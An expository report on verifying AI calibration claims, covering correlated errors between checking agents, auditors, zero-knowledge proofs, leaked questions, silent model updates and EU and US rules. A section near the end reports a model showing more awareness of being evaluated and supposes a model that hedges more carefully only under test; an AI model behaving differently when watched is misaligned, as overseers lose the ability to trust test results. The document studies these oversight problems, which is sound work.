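Correlated errors are a bigger problem when one agent checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

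p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, then 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both when their errors are independent. That share rises to about 2.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to a maximum of 5% if the first model accepts every false claim that the second does. Each model's separate calibration statement would be the same in all three cases.

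Shared errors are common. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five data sets and found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. They also trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for models from different families.

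Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Voting doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A chain that bases its confidence on agreement between agents would probably be overconfident on questions like these.

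Operators can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The method detects those six errors but misses the other four, where the models are wrong without contradicting themselves. It detects very few shared errors in models trained to be consistent, so a low count is weak evidence that a chain is safe.

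The most reliable solution is to test the chain as one system, comparing its final confidence with the accuracy of its final answers, and to issue one statement for it. If that isn't possible, the tester can run the agents on the same questions and count how often they fail together. A developer who has only separate statements for the agents should report the full range those statements allow, which in the example is 0.5% to 5% even if negative correlations are ruled out.

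Sokolov and colleagues address a different correlation, which affects the margin of error on a chain's score. In one example, they multiply the scores of two credit models, 0.913 and 0.906, to get 0.827. Both scores came from the same 300 cases, so an unusually easy sample would have raised both. Allowing for this gives an interval from 0.787 to 0.867, and ignoring it makes the interval 23.6% too narrow. In the simulated agent checks, the interval would be 11% too narrow, and a policy that required 0.77 would then allow an action that it would escalate under the correct interval. This correction doesn't account for two agents failing on the same case, so a chain's statement needs to account for both correlations.

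Replacing one agent should void the statement for the whole chain, because the new agent's errors may overlap differently with the other agents' errors. If a developer updates some part of a ten-agent product every week, the results of a month-long test will always be out of date. Such a product would need an automatic recheck after every update, with test questions that pass through the whole chain.

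## Who can verify the figures

The specimen calibration statement names a university pharmacy department as the tester. Other organisations could run a similar test, but they differ in what they can see and what they would gain from a good result.

| Verifier | Access it needs | What it can certify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, which it already has, and graded answers | Calibration on questions it chose, even before release | Grading |
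| Customer | Ordinary use of the service, and the outcomes of its own cases | Calibration on its own cases | Staff time |
| Public benchmark with hidden questions | Ordinary use of the service | How many systems compare on the same questions | Writing new questions as old ones leak |
| Accredited laboratory | A fixed version of the system, and cases from its intended use | That a named version gave these results under a documented method | Fees for graders and assessors |
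| Regulator | Legal power to demand records and tests | That a system meets a legal requirement | Specialist staff |
| Cryptographic proof | The provider's cooperation, and graded reference cases | That a hidden model's calibration error on those cases is below a limit | Computing |

### When the seller picks the test

Developers can test their systems earlier and more cheaply than anyone else, and only they can check every version before release. But they also sell the systems, and they can choose the test questions, the measure and the results they publish.

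By reporting only its best test result, a developer can mislead readers without faking anything. Suppose a system's answers at 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, and the developer tests it on ten separate sets of 100 such answers. The standard deviation of each result is 4 points, so the best of the ten will average about 86%. The usual 95% interval around 86% runs from 79% to 93%, which includes 90%, so a reader who saw only that result would have no good evidence of overconfidence. All ten sets together would show 80%, with a margin of 2.5 points.

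Companies have used this kind of selection on public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

Choosing a favorable measure can be just as misleading. The seller of the system that put 74% on every answer could advertise an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. The seller of the model that overestimated its chances on open conjectures could instead quote its ranking score of 0.714. Both numbers would be accurate, but neither would reflect the system's main fault.

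A developer can reduce suspicion of its own figures by publishing its test plan in advance, including the source of the questions, the sample size and the measures, and then publishing whatever it finds. Medical journals require similar registration for clinical trials. Publishing the plan and all the results prevents the developer from reporting only the best of several results, but it does not help if the planned questions are unrepresentative.

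### Customers and hidden benchmarks

Customers have little reason to overrate a product they rely on, and they can test it on the questions they care about, but grading the answers takes a lot of work. If two pharmacists each spend ten minutes on each of 200 answers given at 90% confidence, the grading takes about 67 hours in total and leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points. Large buyers may find this worthwhile, as the energy companies in the 2006 British weather survey did, but small ones probably won't repeat it after every update.

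Customers' ordinary records are a poor substitute for a planned test. If a hospital's pharmacists check only answers with confidence below 80%, they will find many of the errors in that group but few among the rest. Their records will make the high-confidence figures look more accurate than they are. Checking a random sample of all answers avoids this.

The organisers of a public benchmark can spread the cost of grading over many systems. They keep the questions or answers secret so that developers can't train on them. However, leading commercial models usually run on servers the developer controls, so the developer receives each question the first time anyone uses it in a test. The organisers then have to trust that the developer won't save the questions and pay somebody to solve them.

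Funding can create a conflict too. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark of hard mathematics problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused the access, but outsiders who had assumed that no developer could see the problems were wrong and had no way to check.

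Even if a benchmark's questions have stayed secret, they may be nothing like the questions a customer asks. A hospital can use such a benchmark to rule out a badly calibrated system, but it still needs results on questions from pharmacists.

### Independent laboratories and certification bodies

An accredited laboratory could keep a stock of unused questions, employ trained graders, and test the version a customer plans to buy. Accreditation bodies could check its work much as they do for laboratories that test thermometers. For example, they could send several laboratories the same 600 answers to grade. If one laboratory graded 510 as correct and another 480, the difference of five percentage points would come entirely from grading.

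Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a competent laboratory still has a reason to please a developer that chose it and pays its fees. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

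The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also more clear-cut than grading legal advice. Still, the experiment is the best reason to think the payment arrangements matter. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund that assigns laboratories and has a second laboratory regrade part of each sample.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes institutions for the related problem of AI systems that make false statements. Certification bodies would assess whether a system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. Industry could set up these bodies itself, or governments could create them by law. The paper proposes evaluating systems both before and after they go into use. The researchers expect this to cost less than policing human speech, because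 people can monitor AI systems more closely and automate much of the checking.

To certify calibration, a certification body would draw a sample of the system's answers and count how many were right, but somebody would first have to settle disputes about which ones were right. A ruling that one answer given at 90% confidence was false would not show that the system was badly calibrated.

Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for propaganda or censorship. They also worry that official rulings could make it harder to correct mistaken beliefs, so they recommend that adjudicators not rely too heavily on precedent. In checking calibration, the danger is small when events show which answer was right, as when a program predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. It is much greater for disputed questions in politics or history,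 where whoever decides which answers are right also decides whether the system was overconfident.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), from AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits, proposes a scale of assurance levels, ranging from brief tests with limited access to audits strong enough to support an international treaty. A calibration statement could include a similar level, because "tested independently" could otherwise mean either a week of ordinary use or months inside the company.

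### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, carried out one of the deepest outside examinations of an AI developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to. Anyone who audits calibration using a company's private data would face many of the same problems, although the assessment did not test confidence figures.

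According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and use of AI. They also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage from the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

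This access let METR compare Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

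The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who had read only the public version could not have made METR's comparison.

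Readers of METR's assessment have a similar problem, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can still see METR's estimates from benchmark scores and its main conclusion, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

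| Published estimate of the speed-up | Value |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's own benchmark index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Someone with only the benchmark figures could reasonably conclude that the speed-up was well below two. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the other evidence it had. They at least know what is missing, because METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them.

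Some reports lose less to redaction. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside these companies, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

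For a calibration test, the company and the auditor should agree on redactions before anyone sees the results. Keeping the questions confidential prevents leaks, and readers lose fairly little, especially if the auditor describes how it sampled the questions. But redacting the number of right answers at each confidence level would leave readers unable to correct the figures.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, although the company gave it free use of its models. METR's access still depended on Anthropic's consent. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's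 work.

These pressures have not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that an earlier risk report from the company did not adequately support its conclusion. One criticism was that the report relied on a small-sample staff survey, when METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

An auditor that refuses the developer's money needs another source of funding, and a charity could not pay for a calibration test after every update of every product.

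Regulators have an advantage over METR because the law can give them access that a company would rather refuse. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the unredacted assessment. A health regulator could require hospitals to report case outcomes that a developer never hears about. But regulators can lack expertise or come under pressure from industry and politicians, and models change faster than most official procedures. A certificate of legal compliance shows only that a system passed, so overseers would still need the measured errors.

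### A proof of calibration from a hidden model

An auditor may be able to check a model's calibration without seeing the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for models that choose from a fixed list of categories. It addresses the risk that a provider could deliberately understate a model's confidence for chosen groups. A lender, for instance, could label some applicants "uncertain" and send them through a long review instead of openly rejecting them. An accuracy test would not detect this because the model's answers would stay the same.

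The method relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It works as follows:

1. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers. A public rule sets the number of confidence bands and the largest calibration error allowed, α.
2. The provider commits to a model. This works like putting the model in a sealed envelope, because the auditor can't look inside and the provider can't swap the contents.
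3. The provider runs the model on every reference case and proves that the committed model produced the resulting probabilities, without revealing them.
4. The provider assigns each answer to a band and proves that it chose the correct one. For every band it keeps hidden totals of the number of answers, their confidence and how many were right.
5. The provider proves whether average confidence and accuracy in each band differ by less than α.
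6. Both sides learn one result, pass or fail.

The provider cannot pass the audit by inventing better confidence figures, because the proof shows that the committed model produced every figure. The auditor learns nothing about the model beyond the result.

Rabanser and colleagues describe a pass as proof that the ECE is below α, but their procedure is stricter because every band has to meet the limit. In the example of 1,000 answers, the gaps were 5, 10 and 0 points and the ECE was 0.06. With α set at 0.08, the system would pass a test of the ECE alone but fail the test of each band because of the 10-point gap at 70% confidence.

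The stricter test needs many answers in every band. If a perfectly calibrated model gave only ten answers at 50% confidence, its accuracy on them would differ from 50% by more than ten points about a third of the time by chance. An auditor therefore has to collect more cases, use fewer bands or choose a limit that allows for chance.

### What the proof detected and what it cost

The researchers altered each of five models to understate its confidence for a particular group, and measured calibration before and after. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every case.

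| Task | ECE before | ECE after | Error in the affected band | Proof time per case | Data exchanged per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying simulated points | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.033 seconds | 0.44 MB |
| Predicting loan repayment | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds | 2.8 MB |
| Predicting income | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds | 4.8 MB |
| Estimating age from a face | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 seconds | 1.27 GB |
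| Sorting pictures into categories | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 | Under 333 seconds | Under 1.27 GB |

The results show why the auditor should look at each band. An auditor who allowed an ECE of 0.05 would have passed the altered loan and income models and failed the unaltered face model. The errors in the affected bands were much easier to see.

The alteration can cause a high error, but so can accidental poor calibration. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate the provider, not evidence of discrimination. The cause may not matter to an overseer, since the figures are wrong either way.

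Proving the results on 1,000 reference cases would take about seven minutes and 2.8 GB of data for the loan model, and nearly four days and 1.27 TB for the face model. The figures for the two image models are partly estimates. The researchers ran both sides of the proof on one laptop, so better hardware should reduce the time. But the face model is thousands of times smaller than a large language model, and larger models need more time and data.

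The proof is also limited by the reference data. If the data contain nobody from the affected group, the provider will pass, because the test never measures the model's confidence for that group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the affected group from their reference data, detection got worse on every task.

Small groups are hard to audit even when the sample includes them. The affected group in the loan data made up about 2% of cases, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 22 cases from it. An auditor who suspects a problem with a group should collect more cases from it, but this requires knowing which groups to suspect. Similarly, in the pharmacist's case, reference data with no questions about interactions would not reveal the 15-point error.

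The cryptographic proof also does not reveal errors in the answer key. It guarantees only that the provider did the arithmetic correctly on the labels it received.

The method can also use reference data that the provider supplies and keeps hidden. This is cheaper because the provider already has suitable cases, but the auditor has to trust the provider to choose representative ones. If the auditor supplies the data, the provider should commit to its model before seeing them, so that it can't tune the model to pass on those cases.

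Because this proof yields only a pass or a fail, it gives an overseer less information than a full calibration statement. It makes most sense where a provider would otherwise refuse any outside test.

### Leaked questions

Every verifier needs questions that the model has not already seen. Suppose 120 of the 600 questions that the system answered with 90% confidence had leaked into its training data, and it gets all 120 right. If it still gets 85% of the other 480 right, its total is 528 out of 600, or 88%. The error would appear to be two percentage points instead of five, so the verifier would probably report good calibration.

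*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' accuracy on a popular public test with their accuracy on more than a thousand new problems written to match it. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. A verifier of confidence figures could compare calibration on old and new questions in the same way, provided the two sets are equally hard.

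New questions drawn from real use are safer than a fixed test, but they soon stop being new, so a verifier has to budget for replacing them. Publishing a benchmark's questions to show that they are fair makes them much less useful for future tests.

### Silent updates

A model can change while an outside group is testing it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one outside assessment, which tested a new OpenAI model for biological risks. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

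One early version, with some safeguards switched off for testing, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The test was useful, but its first results applied to a version that OpenAI replaced within two weeks. A calibration test on the same timetable would leave testers a week to grade the updated version's answers.

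After release, users usually cannot tell whether a service still runs the tested version. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version is running would be commercially useful and appears feasible with current methods. With such proof, auditors could tell when an update had invalidated their results.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for producing such proofs. The provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a particular response. The computational overhead has fallen quickly. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a language model normally. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable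 inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

Proving every answer is still far too expensive, but spot checks could be affordable. If a proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as an ordinary answer, proving one answer in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the computing bill. The provider must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove, or it could use the tested model only for those.

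*TOPLOC*, a method that needs less computation, stores a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations. In its developers' experiments, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the person checking the fingerprint needs a copy of the model to rerun the calculation, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

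These methods establish which model gave an answer but not whether its confidence is well calibrated, so a user also needs a calibration statement for that model. A proof that covers only the model would also not detect a change in its search tool, which could affect accuracy as much as a change in the model.

### Changes in use, and models that recognise tests

An unchanged model can become badly calibrated when its users or their questions change. Without grading any answers, verifiers can look for early signs of this by comparing the share of answers at each confidence level in the test with the share in current use. If 60% of test answers carried 90% confidence and 80% of current ones do, something has changed and the old results may no longer apply. Matching shares do not show that the old results still apply, because the shares could stay the same while, for example, pharmacists switched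 from asking about doses to asking about interactions.

A difference could also mean that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, a finding repeated in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). This finding comes from safety tests and is not evidence that the model states different confidence figures under test. But a model that hedged more carefully whenever it noticed a test would have a good calibration record that did not apply to its ordinary work.

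A model can respond differently to questions that look like a test and questions that don't. A cryptographic commitment to one model doesn't prevent this, and neither does using an independent verifier, since a university's test can be as easy to recognise as a developer's. The most direct remedy is to grade a sample of answers that the system has already given to real users, with their permission. Where this isn't possible, the verifier can mix test questions into ordinary traffic, word them as users would, and check whether the same question gets a different confidence figure in an obvious test.

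## What laws, standards and developers now require or publish

Most legal duties to disclose an AI system's performance concern its accuracy, and a seller can meet them without testing the system's confidence figures. For example, a seller could truthfully describe the three-level system in the 1,000-answer example as 74% accurate. A buyer could not tell from this that only 85% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right.

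### Accuracy and interpretation in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most detailed disclosure duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps diagnose patients. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the instructions for use to state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" that buyers can expect. *Article 15* repeats this duty and requires the level of accuracy to be appropriate. Neither article mentions calibration, uncertainty or confidence figures.

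The EU AI Act arguably covers uncertainty estimates. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". If a system prints 90% beside an answer, that figure is part of its output, and nobody can interpret it properly without knowing how often such answers are right. Article 14 adds that providers must enable overseers to interpret the output correctly and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A pharmacist who sees 90% beside answers about drug interactions would struggle to do either without knowing that only 75% of those answers are right.

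The argument has weaknesses. The duties to help people interpret the output apply only "where applicable" or "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could claim that general staff training is enough. Article 13 lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its drafters could have added calibration. The Act also does not require a system to display confidence, so a provider worried about the broader reading could remove the confidence figure.

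A court or regulator could adopt the broader reading, but providers would still not know which calibration measure to use, how many answers to test or how large an error is acceptable.

The Act covers some other entries in a calibration statement better. The instructions must describe the intended purpose, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy, and any necessary maintenance, including software updates. They must also describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate". But they don't have to give the number of test cases or name the tester. For most uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own compliance.

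### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

As of December 2026, none of these duties is in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July.

| High-risk systems | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit scoring, education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
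| Products covered by the laws in Annex I | Medical devices, lifts, toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows. The legislators blamed the delay partly on late technical standards and partly on late arrangements for assessing compliance in the member states.

A system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but rewording the instructions that make a model state its confidence might not, even though it could invalidate an old calibration test.

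The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for certain Annex I products, including medical devices, where the law on those products already gives equivalent protection. If the pharmacist's system counts as a medical device, the Act's requirements for it would start to apply in August 2028 at the earliest and could be narrower than those in the current text.

### European and international standards

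The Act leaves most technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, transparency and human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the provider's system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Publication by CEN and CENELEC alone doesn't create this presumption.

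In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, on quality management, the first standard written to support the Act. That month, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the transparency and human-oversight standards as under development. Those standards could cover confidence figures in more detail.

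| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published by July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | German project began in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | Estimating uncertainty in AI systems | Registered as a project, August 2024 |
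| ISO/IEC 42007 | Designing schemes to assess AI systems | Draft open for comment until November 2026 |

The accuracy standard is the most obvious place for a calibration requirement. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a document with terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy for every sector. It does not mention calibration, but the scope it describes would allow a calibration requirement. The drafters could, for instance, require a provider whose system displays probabilities to report how often answers at each probability level were right.

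ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have a project specifically on uncertainty in AI systems. The proposal, BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, lists nine related standards, published or in preparation, and notes that none covers uncertainty in detail. The new document would define terms, compare methods and set requirements, because the field needs "objectively verifiable criteria". ISS's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, shows that the project was registered in August 2024. The project covers developing and using methods for estimating uncertainty, so developers might be able to comply without telling customers how well their estimates performed.

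Existing certificates are easy to misread. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, much as other management standards do for quality or security, so a company can hold a valid certificate and still sell a system whose uncertainty estimates are badly wrong.

ISO/IEC 42007, a draft standard on designing schemes to assess AI systems themselves, may be a better model for calibration. OIML's *International Standards on AI* describes it as particularly relevant to legal metrology, the regulation of measuring instruments such as shop scales and petrol pumps. A scheme for assessing AI confidence could specify who chooses the test questions, how many answers are needed and when the result expires.

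### The Fraunhofer catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) explicitly asks for evidence about confidence figures. This AI Assessment Catalog, published by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is a voluntary guide for developers and auditors. Its chapter on uncertainty estimation warns that neural networks often give high confidence even to blatant mistakes.

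A developer who follows the chapter has to:

1. decide whether the application needs an uncertainty estimate, and justify the decision in detail if it does not
2. choose the form of the estimate, such as a probability or a label of "low", "medium" or "high"
3. choose at least one measure of the estimate's quality, such as the Brier score or the expected calibration error (ECE), and set a target range for it
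4. justify the method that produces the estimate and any later correction
5. test the estimate on data that nobody used to train or correct the system, and document the results
6. deliberately trigger any automatic response to high uncertainty, such as sending a case to a person, to check that it works.

The first step addresses a problem in the EU Act, which lets a provider avoid questions about a confidence figure by removing it. Under the catalogue, a provider must also explain why it left the figure out.

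The catalogue also warns that errors can be concentrated in particular cases. For example, a system that detects people may be overconfident about those in bright clothes but still meet its overall target. Developers can name such subsets in advance and must then test them specifically. In the 1,000-answer example, a developer with a target ECE of at most 0.08 would pass with 0.06. If the developer had also named drug interactions as a subset, testing that subset would have exposed the 15-point error.

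Developers choose the measure and the target, though, and one measure is enough, so the system that gave every answer 74% confidence could pass with an ECE of 0. The chapter sets no minimum sample size and does not require developers to give a margin of error or publish the results. An outside auditor could challenge a weak target, but a customer who saw only the words "meets the catalogue" would learn little.

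Under the catalogue, developers must set intervals for rechecking reliability after release, according to how quickly they expect conditions to change. For a system that detects road users, the catalogue suggests this might mean an annual check on whether the system recognises new kinds of road user, such as people on e-scooters. If the system no longer meets its targets, the developer must tell users and, if necessary, update it or shut it down.

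### General-purpose models and the computing threshold

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, separately from high-risk systems. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document how they tested a model and the results. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. The European Commission has also endorsed a voluntary code of practice for these providers.

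Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova argue that providers of general-purpose models should have to supply uncertainty estimates, which they link to seven articles of the Act. Under Article 14, for example, an overseer could use low confidence to spot likely errors. Under Article 11, on technical documentation, they want providers to report "calibration plots and errors", which is very close to a calibration statement.

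Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova's mapping shows that uncertainty estimates could help providers meet these duties, but it does not show that the Act requires such estimates. The seven articles apply to high-risk systems, so they affect a general-purpose model only when somebody uses it in one. The researchers also accept that uncertainty methods do not guarantee good estimates, particularly on inputs unlike the training data. A law that required estimates would therefore also need to require that they be tested.

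Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova identify a further conflict within the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and providers of such models have extra duties, including adversarial testing. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several models and see how far their answers differ. If a single model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, it would be below the threshold, but an ensemble of five would take 2 × 10²⁵ and could exceed it. The provider would then face these extra duties because it tried to make its model safer. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova ask whether the count should leave out computation used for this purpose.

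A recital in the Act gives some support for leaving the extra training out of the count, because it describes the count as covering activities intended to improve a model's capabilities. But ensembles often improve accuracy too, so a provider could struggle to show that the extra training was only for estimating uncertainty.

The conflict mainly affects developers just below the threshold who want to train ensembles. The largest models are above the threshold anyway, and the other methods (asking a model to state its confidence, repeating a question or fitting a correction to graded answers) add little or nothing to training.

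A bigger obstacle to a general duty is that calibration varies by task, so no single result can describe a general-purpose model. It would make more sense to put the duty on whoever sells the model for a particular use, such as answering pharmacists' questions, and to require the developer to supply the access needed for testing.

### American rules for medical AI

In the United States, some of the most specific disclosure duties apply to companies that sell certified health-record software. Since January 2025, the federal rule HTI-1 has required these companies to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. The attributes include the tool's output, its intended use, warnings about use outside its scope, and who carried out any external test.

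The attributes also include "quantitative measures of performance", which must cover the tool's validity and fairness on data from the same source as the training data and on data from elsewhere. The rule does not name calibration as a required measure, so a company could report only how well a tool ranks patients by risk. For tests on data from elsewhere, the company can also state that the information is not available.

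In December 2025, the federal health-IT office proposed removing these requirements, which it calls "model card" requirements, as part of a wider deregulation. The proposal would end one of the few US requirements to disclose who tested a medical prediction tool and on what data. Hospitals could still demand the information in their contracts.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-enabled medical devices before companies can sell them. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and includes an example of a model card. Even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

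A confidence interval on a device's performance also doesn't show whether the probabilities it reports are accurate. Suppose a device flags every scan to which it assigns at least a 50% chance of cancer, and it flags 90 of the 100 scans that show cancer. Its sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of about six percentage points, whether it assigned the flagged scans 55% or 99%. A doctor who relies on those probabilities needs a separate test of their calibration.

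FDA clearance does not by itself show that an AI-enabled device's probabilities have been verified. Most of these devices reach the market because the manufacturer has shown that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device's probabilities were never tested, equivalence to it is poor evidence that the new device's are accurate.

### Reporting in medical research

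Medical researchers have a clearer norm in TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024 for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Under the checklist, researchers should specify how they measured performance. It lists calibration as an example, along with discrimination (how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't). Researchers should also report results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

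Several other items match entries in a calibration statement. Researchers should define the outcome, describe any steps to keep the people assessing it from being influenced by other information, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest. A hospital could therefore build much of its calibration statement from a well-reported study if it uses the same version of the model on similar patients.

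Many studies of prediction models have not reported calibration. Collins and colleagues found in 2014 that 67% of 78 papers testing existing models on new patients did not report evaluating it. In 2015, the original TRIPOD checklist and its accompanying guidance recommended reporting calibration. But Christodoulou and colleagues found that 79% of 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 comparing machine learning with an older statistical method did not address calibration.

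The two reviews suggest that a checklist changes little unless journals enforce it. They covered different kinds of study, so they do not show that reporting got worse. They also predate TRIPOD+AI, and practice may have improved since.

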